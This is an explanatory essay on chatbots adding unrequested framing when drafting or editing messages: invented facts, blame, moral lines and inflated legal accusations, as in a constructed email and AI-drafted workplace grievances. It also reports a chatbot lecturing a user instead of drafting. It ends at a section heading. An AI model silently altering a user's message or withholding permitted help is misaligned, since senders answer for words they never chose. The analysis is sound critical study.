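# Unrequested framing in text that chatbots draft or edit

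## How chatbots draft and edit messages, and what framing is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude help people write much of their everyday correspondence. A user may ask for an email based on a few notes, paste in a complaint to be tidied, or ask only for the commas to be fixed. The chatbot's text is usually fluent, but sometimes it also blames a colleague, adds an uplifting line or takes a moral position that the user never expressed. Framing, a term from communication research, is what a text includes and emphasizes, and therefore what it presents as the problem, the cause, the party at fault and the appropriate response. Unrequested framing is framing in the chatbot's text that neither the user's words nor the ordinary conventions of the task call for.

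A constructed example shows the behaviour in a small space. An office worker types: "March figures from Dan's team came Thursday, two days late, so the client report goes out Monday. Tell my manager Maria." The chatbot returns this draft:

> Hi Maria, Despite my repeated reminders, Dan's team once again failed to deliver the March figures on time. They arrived on Thursday, two days late. The client report will therefore go out on Monday. I am confident that together we can turn this setback into an opportunity.

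Much of this is right, including that the figures came on Thursday, two days late, and that the report goes out on Monday. But the "repeated reminders" are an invented fact, since there are none in the notes. "Once again" adds an invented pattern, because it implies at least two late deliveries and the user reported only one. "Failed" is a blaming verb, where the user wrote only "came". The last sentence is a motivational close with no basis in the notes. Maria can't tell these additions from the rest, and if she asks Dan about the reminders, the user will have to explain why the message mentioned them.

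An invented email is useful because a reader can check every word of the draft against two short sentences of notes, which is rarely so easy with real correspondence. It does not show how often chatbots add unrequested framing.

### Three tasks, by how much the user supplies

A chatbot can add more when the user gives it less text to work from. When it drafts from notes, the user supplies the facts and perhaps a preferred tone, and the chatbot writes all the sentences, as in the message to Maria. A real example comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which quoted Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, on how she writes to parents. She writes a note without worrying about the wording, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, rereads the result and has it edited again if it is not quite right. She says she gets fewer complaints. Her notes may well be blunter than the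 messages parents see, but the softer tone is a change she asked for.

When a chatbot rewrites a full draft, it starts from the user's sentences. Suppose the office worker had typed "Hi Maria, the March figures from Dan's team came Thursday, two days late, so the client report goes out Monday" and asked for something more formal. The worker would have chosen the facts, their order and the neutral verb "came", and the chatbot's job would have been to change the register. A request to correct only the grammar is narrower still. If the draft said "Dans team", the worker would want the apostrophe added and the rest left as it was.

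Real requests don't always fit these categories. For example, "make this sound better" could permit almost any amount of rewriting. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 55 people access to a large language model, or LLM, the kind of program behind a chatbot, while they wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked it for ideas or a critique. Others wrote an opening paragraph and had it finish the rest, or had it write the whole essay, and 12 refused to let it generate any of their text. The researchers based five instructions on these habits and tried them on older student essays: general revision, minimal edits, grammar only, completion of an unfinished essay, and expansion. Completion and expansion fall between drafting and rewriting, because the chatbot adds sentences to the user's own.

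Models could also change a text's meaning when told to fix only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. A model given that instruction rewrote the sentence so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

The best measurement of how the user's input affects the result comes from political writing, so it is only suggestive for email. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults respond to political propositions with a number from 0 to 100 for how far they agreed, a few bullet points of reasons, and a full paragraph. A chatbot then wrote a paragraph from just one of these, which the writer could edit. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs came from a chatbot, rated how the writer came across in each version. When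 the chatbot had only the number, ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 100-point scales. Bullet points barely reduced the shift (10.2). A full paragraph reduced it to 6.0 points when the chatbot was asked to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it.

Those averages include changes that many writers would welcome, such as seeming clearer, so they don't measure unrequested framing alone. Even so, it is surprising that notes giving reasons constrained the text only slightly more than a bare number did. If the same is true of email, the office worker's two sentences of notes gave less protection than even a clumsy finished draft would have.

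### How many people write this way

Gallup (2026) found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Writing is the most common use. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey from the second quarter of the year, 51% of workers who use AI did so for writing and editing, or roughly a quarter of all workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, with 32% of workers saying they had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions.

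Neither number is specific to email. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of American adults from April, 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, another 23% would consider it, and 52% would not. But resistance to AI writing in general is weakening. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% about a year earlier, and 17% do so at least weekly, up from 12%.

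For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Unlike survey results, their figures don't depend on what people remember and admit to. The team included economists at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, more than any other topic. About two-thirds of all writing requests, at work or elsewhere, asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user had provided. That count includes translation and summaries as well as editing, so rewriting and correction make up less than two-thirds of writing requests.

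Writing also fell as a share of ChatGPT use, from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Total messages grew more than fivefold over that year, so the number of writing requests must have at least tripled. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the leading uses. Writing remains more common in work messages than in private ones, according to the September figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, found that requests for business correspondence follow the working day, with a slight peak between 10 and 11 a.m.

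In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, workers reported using 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no change at all. The survey covered ten kinds of work, including data analysis and record keeping, so the figures may be different for messages. A person may read an email to their manager more carefully than a spreadsheet summary, or less carefully if they have many emails to get through.

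### From predicting text to following instructions

A chatbot begins as a language model that developers train to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. This stage is called pre-training. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but is awkward to use. For example, in Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because its training text contains lists of such questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, preference training makes the model produce more of the answers that raters prefer. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such ratings.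 They then use reinforcement learning, a process of trial and scoring, to adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI described a recipe of this kind in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with 40 contractors ranking the answers. A reward model can also score several drafts from a finished chatbot so that the user gets only the highest-scoring one. For some tasks, as Chatterji and colleagues explain, developers can skip the raters and score answers against a known solution. An email to Maria has no known solution, so its score has to depend on somebody's taste or a model's estimate of it. The result of these steps is an instruction-tuned model, which is a language model trained further on example answers and on judgements of answers to do what users ask.

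### What framing is

Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives the definition that best fits this subject. He complained that scholars across the social sciences used the word casually, without defining it. In his definition, a writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience). The selection favours a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral evaluation, remedy, or some combination of these. In Entman's example, American journalists during the cold war picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and presented US support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can contain several of these four parts, though many sentences contain none, and a frame need not include them all.

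The draft to Maria has all four. In the notes, the problem is timing. The figures were late, so the report goes out Monday. In the draft, the problem is a team that keeps missing deadlines, and the cause is people who ignored reminders rather than a late delivery. "Failed" adds a moral evaluation, and mentioning the reminders strengthens it by clearing the sender of blame. The closing line recommends that everyone pull together and treat the setback as an opportunity, which doesn't fit the problem the draft describes.

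Removing the invented details would not remove the frame. A shorter version, also constructed, reads: "Dan's team failed to deliver the March figures on time, and the client report will therefore go out on Monday." A fact-checker with the user's notes would have to pass this, because "failed to deliver on time" is one accurate way to say that the figures were late. But the sentence opens with Dan's team and a shortcoming, so a manager could reasonably take it as a complaint, even though the user may have meant only to explain a date.

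People can choose differently when the same options are described in different but equally accurate ways. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% of people preferred the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky instead described the options by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. One verb in an email about spreadsheets may well have a smaller effect. But both descriptions state the same facts, so checking a text for accuracy is not enough to show that its framing is neutral.

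Omission works the same way. "The March figures are in, and the client report goes out Monday" is also true to the notes, and it places no blame on Dan. But it doesn't give Maria the reason for the date, which the user had thought worth including. Entman held that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. He argued that journalists can follow every rule of "objective" reporting and still produce a story in which one interpretation dominates. So a chatbot that softened every message could still be accused of framing.

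Entman located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. He assumed that communicators put frames into texts through their own judgements, conscious or not. When a chatbot drafts an email, the framing may not match the sender's judgement, and the email may be harsh about Dan even though the sender's own view of him is mild. A frame in a text may not influence the reader, but even a passing phrase can stand out if it matches what the reader already believes. If Maria has long suspected that Dan's team is unreliable, "once again" may be the only part of the email she remembers.

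## When an addition counts as unrequested

An addition doesn't count as unrequested just because the user did not type it. A 47-word email written from 21 words of notes has to contain words that the user did not supply. The office worker typed neither "Hi" nor "once again", but nobody would object to the greeting. An addition can also be unrequested without the user having forbidden it. Nobody ends a request with "and don't invent any reminders", because nobody expects to need to.

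A more useful test has three steps, and it works on one addition at a time.

1. Is the addition in the user's material? The material is the notes or draft, the instruction that came with it, and whatever plainly follows from them.
2. If not, is it a convention of the genre, such as a greeting in an email?
3. If not, would the user have to stand behind it, as a claim or as an attitude?

If the answers are no, no and yes, the addition is unrequested.

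The user's material includes its meaning as well as its wording. If a user writes that the figures came on Thursday, two days late, a chatbot can safely write that they "arrived" on Thursday or that they were due on Tuesday. A stronger word such as "failed" is partly an addition, because it carries a reproach.

Conventions are easier to apply too broadly. One check is whether the recipient would notice if the phrase were missing. Maria might find an email without a greeting a little curt, but she probably wouldn't miss the line about turning a setback into an opportunity. Frequency isn't a good guide, because if chatbots end enough emails on an uplifting note, such endings will become common whether or not any sender wanted them. A routine phrase can also change what an email says. "I apologize for the inconvenience" is standard from an airline, but in this email the worker would be accepting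 blame for Dan's delay.

The invented reminders are a claim the worker would have to back up or withdraw. An attitude can't be false in quite the same way, but if Maria forwards the email and Dan asks why the worker is so annoyed, the worker still has to defend or disown annoyance that the chatbot added.

| Wording in the draft to Maria | In the user's material? | Convention of a work email? | Would the user have to stand behind it? | Unrequested? |
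|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi Maria" | Only the name | Yes | No | No |
| "will therefore go out on Monday" | Yes | Not needed | Yes | No |
| "Despite my repeated reminders" | No | No | Yes, as a claim | Yes |
| "once again" | No | No | Yes, as a claim | Yes |
| "failed to deliver" | The lateness, but not the reproach | No | Yes, as an attitude | Yes, the reproach |
| "I am confident that together we can…" | No | No | Yes, as an attitude | Yes |

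The test also covers invented details that have nothing to do with framing. If the chatbot had written that the figures came on Thursday afternoon, the worker would have to vouch for the time of day. But that detail wouldn't change the problem or who is to blame for it, so it would be an ordinary factual error.

The same steps apply to omissions. If the chatbot had dropped "two days late", it would matter whether the worker had asked for a shorter message, whether such emails usually leave out that kind of detail, and whether the worker would have to explain why it was missing.

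### Hard cases

Most disagreements will be about the scope of the request, meaning the changes and additions the user has authorized, either explicitly or through the evident purpose of the task. A few invented cases illustrate the difficulties.

Suppose the worker asks the chatbot to "make this stronger". The chatbot could write "Because the March figures came two days late, the client will not get the report until Monday", which gets its force from facts the worker supplied. "This delay is unacceptable" is more doubtful. It expresses a harsher attitude than the notes did, but the worker asked for force and might well want it. "This is a recurring problem" is out of scope because the notes mention only one late delivery. A request for a stronger message allows the chatbot to express a wider range of attitudes, but not to add factual claims or claims about other people's motives, such as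 "Dan's team does not take deadlines seriously".

"Make it professional" mainly authorizes a change of register. If the worker had written "Dan's lot were late again and I'm sick of it", a professional version would be "Dan's team delivered the figures late again". This removes the anger, which is probably what the worker wanted, and keeps "again", which this time is the worker's own word. A version that thanked Dan's team for its continued partnership would go too far, and so would one that dropped the complaint. People disagree about what professional writing sounds like, and a warm closing line is normal in some offices, but a chatbot that has seen none of the office's emails can't know whether this is one of them.

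A formal complaint is harder to judge, because complaints normally assign blame. Imagine a tenant whose notes read: "Heating broke 3 November. Told the agent on the 4th and the 11th. Still broken. Want it fixed and money off the rent." A letter can state that the agent "has failed to repair the heating despite two requests", although the same verb was out of place in the email to Maria, because a complaint needs an accusation and the notes support this one. "You have deliberately ignored me" would be an unrequested addition. Letters of complaint often contain lines like that, but this tenant alleged a failure to act and said nothing about intent. The accusation has to come from the tenant, so if the notes don't identify who was at fault, the chatbot can leave a marked blank or ask.

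In other cases the user's own draft is unfair. The worker might paste in "Dan's team is lazy and always late" and ask the chatbot to tidy it. Any villainising is the worker's, so a chatbot that leaves the sentence alone adds no framing. If it changes the sentence to "Dan's team sometimes struggles with deadlines" without telling the worker, it does add framing, even though the new version is kinder and probably more accurate. The worker would be sending Maria an assessment they don't hold. Most people would prefer the second sentence as a description of a colleague, so it is easy to overlook that the worker didn't ask for the change.

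When a user asks only for grammar corrections, a chatbot should not add even a missing greeting. Some errors, though, can't be corrected without guessing what the writer meant. In "After missing the deadline, I wrote to Dan," the strict reading is that the writer missed the deadline, but the writer may well have meant that Dan did. Changing the sentence to "After Dan missed the deadline, I wrote to him" would blame Dan on a guess. The chatbot should leave the sentence as it is and point out the ambiguity.

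When the scope is unclear and stopping to ask would be tiresome, the narrower reading is usually safer. A user can see straight away that a draft is too mild and ask for more, but an extra claim is easier to miss, particularly in a fluent paragraph that is otherwise correct.

### Advice beside the draft and words within it

A chatbot's opinion of a message can be harmless advice in a separate note but unrequested framing in the message itself. If the chatbot returns the worker's text with a note underneath suggesting that "always late" might be hard to prove, the worker can take the advice or ignore it, and Maria never sees the note. If the chatbot writes its opinion into the email, the worker has to find it first, and if the worker misses it, Maria will read it as the worker's own opinion.

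Advice can also cause problems. In August 2026, a user complained on OpenAI's community forum that what should have been a brief drafting task became an argument lasting more than an hour. According to the user, ChatGPT offered its own opinions on what the user should and shouldn't say, though the user wanted help with the text and had not asked for moral guidance or editorial comment. The request concerned the user's belief that a dating website may use automated tactics to keep people engaged. This is one user's side of a dispute, so it can't show how common such exchanges are or whether the chatbot had a point.

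If the account is accurate, the chatbot's opinions stayed outside the message, so they were not unrequested framing. The problem is that the chatbot gave them instead of the draft. A user who gets a finished email can skip a sentence of caution below it in seconds, but a chatbot that makes its help depend on winning an argument has in effect refused.

Some cases fall in between. A chatbot may offer a blunt version and a gentler one, or soften a line and say so below the draft. Both leave the choice with the user, although the second relies on the user reading past the end of the draft. But if a chatbot sends the email itself, as some now can, advice may come too late. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be impossible to reverse. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*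 record that, a month earlier, the company had added principles for models that take actions. Under these principles, a model should keep to an agreed scope, like a consultant working for a client, and should minimize and disclose irreversible steps. OpenAI wrote them with actions in mind, but applied to text, they would mean that an agent shouldn't send Maria an accusation that the worker hasn't seen.

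### What the developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal a reading. That settles the easier cases, including grammar-only requests. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to consider why someone is asking. A person who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any others. Similarly, when editing a message, Claude would mention that "always late" is risky but leave it in.

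OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where specific instructions run out, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". This could help with drafting, because a model that understands what the office worker is trying to do will add nothing about Dan, but freedom to go beyond the notes also leaves more room for error.

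According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The update also asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms. These two ideas correspond roughly to the user's material and the conventions of the genre. Memory complicates the first. If the worker complained to the chatbot last month about another late delivery from Dan's team, "once again" would be true and would come from the user, but the worker didn't choose to tell Maria about it. An earlier remark can help a chatbot understand a request, but it belongs in the message only if the user has brought it into this task.

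Both companies discourage moralizing. Askell and Carlsmith list habits that would make Claude annoying and less useful, including lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and sounding preachy or paternalistic. Inserting a moral line into someone's email would presumably count, though the list doesn't distinguish remarks to the user from text written for the user to send. OpenAI has given a reason that concerns its own influence. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, warns that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to a moral opinion that a chatbot adds to a great many people's emails, perhaps more so, since readers would attribute it to the senders.

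Objectivity is a sensible standard for answering questions but an awkward one for drafting. The defaults in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". But the tenant with the broken heating wants a letter that takes the tenant's side, and a balanced account of the agent's difficulties would be a disservice. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI placed as many instructions as possible at a level that users can override implicitly, partly to avoid being paternalistic. For instance, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, asking for a letter of complaint ought to override a general preference for balance, though it would not permit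 the model to tilt the letter further than the tenant did.

The published rules are least clear about invented claims in a text that someone else will send. Askell and Carlsmith set a very high standard of honesty, but they apply it only to Claude's sincere first-person assertions. They exempt performative assertions, where both parties know the words don't express Claude's views, and give a persuasive essay as an example. An email in the office worker's name looks like another. If so, Claude doesn't break any rule about its own honesty by writing "despite my repeated reminders", and the phrase becomes a false statement only when the worker sends it.

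Two other passages narrow this gap. The first says Claude should never try to create false impressions in a user's mind, including by deceptive framing or selective emphasis, and a worker who asks for an email based on notes will naturally assume that the facts in it come from the notes. But a model may add the reminders only because such emails often contain them, and then it may not be "trying" to create a false impression. In the second, Askell and Carlsmith hold what Claude does on its own judgement to a higher standard than what someone has asked it to do. The worker asked only for an email about a date, so the added accusation should have to meet that higher standard. This seems to be the best basis in the constitution for objecting to unrequested framing, but it comes from a discussion of harm in general and takes some interpretation to apply here.

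OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec may leave more to the model's judgement. The company changed some default behaviours and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for drafting, where requests like "make this stronger" have no obvious answer, though better examples might not change what the models write.

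### Whether an assistant may change a message silently

An assistant sometimes has good reason to step in. The worker might accuse Dan of stealing from the company without evidence, and could then face a defamation claim. An employee might resign in a fury at midnight, or admit liability for an accident while trying to be polite. A decent human assistant would speak up in all of these cases, and a chatbot should too, rather than only fix the spelling. Speaking up would also protect Dan, who isn't in the conversation to defend his own interests. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should avoid helping someone make defamatory claims about real people.

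These are reasons to warn the user or, in a bad enough case, to decline to write the sentence. It is less clear that they ever justify changing the message without telling the user. One could argue for a silent change because warnings irritate people, as the forum complaint suggests, and many users won't read them. The employee who resigned at midnight may be grateful the next morning for a milder letter. And a user determined to smear a colleague will restore the accusation once the chatbot mentions removing it.

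But the chatbot rarely knows enough to make such a change safely. Whether an accusation is defamatory usually depends on whether it is true, and the user has the evidence. Suppose an employee reports that a manager has been harassing her, and the chatbot changes "harassment" to "some uncomfortable interactions". If the report is true, the chatbot has weakened it where it most needed to be plain. The company may treat the message as a grumble instead of a complaint it has to investigate. She may not find out until someone asks why she didn't say "harassment" at the time.

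A silent change also achieves little that an open one can't. If the chatbot tells the determined user that it won't write the accusation, he can type it himself, but he could also do that after a silent edit, once he reread the message. The person who would have welcomed the softer letter can accept it when the chatbot offers it. That leaves users who would have objected if they had known, and their objection is a reason against making the change. Askell and Carlsmith take the same position for Claude. They count it as a fault to help with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why", and they want Claude to be open about any part of a task that it isn't doing, even when it doesn't give its reasons.

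A chatbot doesn't need to point out changes that the user has already authorized, such as each corrected comma or typo when the user asked for a proofread. For a change of substance, the notice can be very short. Under an edited email, the chatbot could write, "I took out the line about Dan stealing because your notes don't mention any evidence. You can put it back if you have some."

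## Added blame and accusation in workplace messages

A chatbot can also add an accusation that the sender never made. In the draft to Maria, a few added words turned a note about a date into a complaint about Dan's team.

### From an event to an accusation

Five kinds of change can turn the late delivery in the office worker's notes into an accusation. Each of the invented examples below still mentions the late delivery but adds a claim that Maria could reasonably ask the worker to support.

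| Change | Sentence | What Maria could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The March figures from Dan's team came on Thursday, two days late." | The date on the file |
| Agentive verb | "Dan's team failed to deliver the March figures on time." | Whether the delay was the team's fault |
| Invented repetition | "Dan's team has once again failed to deliver its figures on time." | An earlier late delivery |
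| Attributed motive | "Dan's team chose to ignore the deadline for the March figures." | What the team knew and intended |
| Label | "Dan's toxic attitude to deadlines has delayed the March figures." | Examples, and some agreement on what "toxic" means |
| Legal category | "Dan's late delivery of the March figures amounts to harassment." | Facts that meet a legal definition |

The subject of an agentive verb is someone who acts. In the notes, the figures "came" late, so the sentence doesn't present anyone as acting. "Dan's team delivered the figures late" makes the team the actor but is still fairly neutral. "Failed to deliver" also implies that the team didn't meet a duty. If the team had spent those two days waiting for data from another department, "failed" would be unfair, but "came late" would still be fair.

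Easily overlooked words such as "again", "continues to" and "ongoing" change how a reader explains an event by implying that it is part of a pattern. Any team can be late once, but a manager may feel obliged to do something about a team that is habitually late.

Motive is harder for either side to check. The notes don't mention what Dan's team knew or wanted, so they don't support the phrase "chose to ignore". Dan can show Maria when he sent the file, but he would struggle to prove that he cared about the deadline.

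Labels such as "toxic" and "bullying" replace the details. A reader who sees only "toxic attitude" can't tell that the complaint was about one spreadsheet and two days. The blog Employment Law Worldview points out that bullying and hostility exist only through particular acts, and that an accused person needs enough detail to admit, deny or explain each one. It warns that people will respond to a blanket allegation by denying all of it.

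Legal terms such as "harassment" have definitions and often trigger procedures. Under British equality law, harassment must relate to a characteristic such as sex or race, or be sexual in nature, so a late spreadsheet doesn't qualify. But British employers must investigate every allegation in a formal complaint that is reasonably capable of investigation, as the employment lawyer Churm (2026) explains in *Grievances Written By A Bot*. If an employer unreasonably fails to follow the official code, a tribunal can raise an award by up to 25%. A chatbot that adds the word "harassment" to a formal complaint could therefore cause an employer to investigate Dan.

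Villainising characterisation is wording that attributes bad motives, a bad character or a pattern of misconduct to a person when the user did not allege it. Examples are "chose to ignore", "toxic" and "once again". "Failed" alone is a reproach but is not villainising. Legal categories vary, since "harassment" implies much more about a person's character than "breach of contract" does.

A chatbot can make several of these changes in one sentence. Mondaq's *Polished complaints cloudy truths*, an article about such complaints in South Africa, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a chatbot "my manager yelled at me once". The chatbot's version reports "sustained harassment and a toxic work environment, which constitutes constructive dismissal". It turns one incident into many, labels the manager's behaviour as harassment, and puts it in a legal category. That category doesn't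 fit, because constructive dismissal normally means that an employee has resigned over the employer's conduct, and this employee hasn't mentioned resigning.

Randy Ai, a Toronto lawyer, gives a similar example in Dobson (2026), *‘It dramatically increases the time HR has to spend on these things'*. An employee who wants a fourth week of vacation runs the request through a chatbot and sends HR a long email accusing the company of breaking employment law. Both examples are hypothetical and illustrate what lawyers believe is happening.

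### Grievances drafted with chatbots

The best documented workplace case is the grievance, a formal complaint by an employee to an employer. In October 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that grievances drafted with AI often contain exaggerated language and broader accusations, without "the natural restraint of a manually written complaint". Its lawyers say this is because employees can copy pages of chatbot text without reviewing them closely, while writing a grievance by hand is slow and deliberate. As a result, some of the strong claims reflect the tool's suggestions more than what the employee meant.

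Pinsent Masons also reported, in *Rise in AI-driven grievances in UK firms creates new challenges for HR* (March 2026), that AI often exaggerates language and makes accusations broader than the employee intended. Laura Kennedy, a lawyer in its Glasgow office, added that AI-driven grievances can appear more hostile and adversarial than they really are. She had also come across a reference to an Act that did not exist. The firm's companion interview, *AI-driven grievances require ‘human centred’ response from UK firms*, describes how a more adversarial account can shut down the informal conversation that might have settled the matter.

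In July 2026 Churm, a partner at the law firm Kingsley Napley, described aggressive language in grievances written with chatbots, which frames even simple issues as legal wrongs. A grievance about one incident of perceived unfairness may cite discrimination, constructive dismissal, whistleblowing, breach of contract and failure to make reasonable adjustments for a disability. She also warned that chatbots may add false assertions to make a grievance more compelling.

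Many of these lawyers' complaints concern problems other than framing, such as 20-page documents and invented case law, which need not misrepresent what the employee thinks of a colleague. Their accounts of the meetings that follow are more useful evidence of framing. Churm writes that some employees can't elaborate on or substantiate the allegations in their own grievances. Employment Law Worldview reports an impression that a number of employees are as surprised by the contents as their employer is, and advises HR staff not to react to an employee's tone "because it probably isn't theirs". An accusation that an employee signed but doesn't recognize is a good candidate for unrequested framing.

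Canadian lawyers also describe a milder change. Lai-King Hum, who runs a Toronto law firm, told Dobson that people filing harassment complaints used to set out who did what and when, but now also explain the law on harassment and fit the events to it. Hum sees nothing wrong with this in itself, though HR takes much longer to deal with such complaints.

Surveys suggest that HR departments believe AI-drafted grievances are common. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a poll of 200 HR professionals, in which 60% suspected AI in at least one grievance and 52% said AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve. The law firm opens by stating that 60% of UK businesses have "handled" grievances generated by AI, which is a stronger claim than suspicion can support. Respondents attributed the difficulty in resolving these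 grievances to overly formal or legalistic language and a lack of personal context, not to added accusations.

The Global Recruiter's *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge* (November 2026) reports a survey of UK HR professionals by the HR information company Brightmine, in which 87% of organizations had seen an increase in grievances written with AI. Among those receiving them, 92% reported "overly complex or exaggerated submissions". That answer combines complexity with exaggeration, so an accurate complaint with too many headings counts the same as an invented campaign of bullying. The most common grievances concerned a relationship with a manager (67%), bullying or harassment (52%) and a relationship with a colleague (49%), so any exaggeration will often be about a particular person.

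Other surveys mainly confirm the trend. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of European business leaders have seen an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims. The insurance and consulting firm Gallagher surveyed 501 UK employers and found that, among those with a rise in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a contributing factor (*AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, Scottish Legal News, December 2026).

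### Why the reports may mislead

HR staff usually have to guess whether an employee used a chatbot. In Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), the employment lawyer Owen John lists signs such as unusual length, many headings, legal terminology and American spelling. He would start with an AI detector, but Lewis Silkin says current detectors are often unreliable. Guessing from style also makes the argument that chatbots produce overblown grievances partly circular, because people use overblown language to identify the AI-drafted ones. They will miss a short, calm complaint written with the same chatbot, and may mistake a pompous letter written without one for AI.

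The firms also largely advise employers, who pay for the extra hours of reading, although Churm advises senior employees too. Their observations could still be right, since employment lawyers see many grievances and most of those cited here tell employers to take a complaint seriously whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. But the documents they hear about are the ones that caused trouble, and the lawyers may be influencing each other. Pinsent Masons' description of exaggerated language and broader accusations is very close to what Lewis Silkin had published five months earlier, so the two together are weaker evidence than they appear.

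A bigger problem is that the lawyers seldom see what the employee asked for. Someone might type "my manager shouted at me on Tuesday, help me tell HR" or "write the strongest harassment complaint you can". An allegation of harassment would be the chatbot's addition only in the first case. Churm's remark about aggressive language is about tools that were asked to write a formal complaint, and that request already calls for something forceful.

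The missing records may exist in some cases. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, notes that Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden mailbox folder that an employer's compliance staff can search. But an employee with a complaint about the company has a good reason to use a private account. If employers searched for the prompts, people might also become afraid to get help with a complaint at all.

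People who file grievances are already angry, and some would write a bitter letter with any tool. Kennedy noticed that a chatbot can repeat users' words back to them and tell them what they would like to hear, which resembles sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Some of the hostility may therefore begin with the employee. Separating the employee's hostility from what the chatbot adds would require complaints from equally angry people who wrote without a chatbot, and the surveys include no such comparison.

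Like the tenant's letter about the heating, a grievance has to include an accusation. Grievances are therefore only weak evidence about emails like the one to Maria, where the worker had no complaint. A chatbot that exaggerates an accusation when asked to write one may add no blame to a routine update, and some tools soften hostile messages.

### Help with a valid complaint

A plain account can understate a serious problem. Suppose an employee writes that her manager "keeps making comments about my body and it's awkward". She may not know that the law could treat this as sexual harassment, or that her employer has a procedure for it. If a chatbot explains this, she can make a complaint that the company is less likely to dismiss. The legal category would describe what she reported without inventing anything.

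Mason's *Breaking the AI loop in grievances* cites the Brightmine research, in which 48.3% of HR professionals think AI can help employees who are unsure how to raise concerns. Gordon's *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* (2026) suggests that employees may be using AI to make up for an imbalance of power. An employer generally has an HR department and can pay for a lawyer, whereas many employees have neither. Gordon advises employers on how to handle these documents, but says that a grievance remains valid even if AI helped to write it.

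Unequal power also makes it harder to interpret reports that employees can't substantiate their grievances. An employee may go quiet in a meeting because the chatbot invented the charge, but an employee who is nervous about facing HR and perhaps a manager may also back away from a true charge.

Some people whose documents read like AI have strong cases. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reports that a claimant known as CX won £53,782.86 after a tribunal upheld 21 complaints of discrimination and harassment. CX later asked the tribunal to reconsider the award, in documents that AI had apparently written. Employment Judge Annand refused the request and said the documents would have been easier to understand in CX's own words. The refusal doesn't cast doubt on the complaints CX had already won, and the case doesn't show that a chatbot helped CX win them.

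### Tribunals and the claimant's own words

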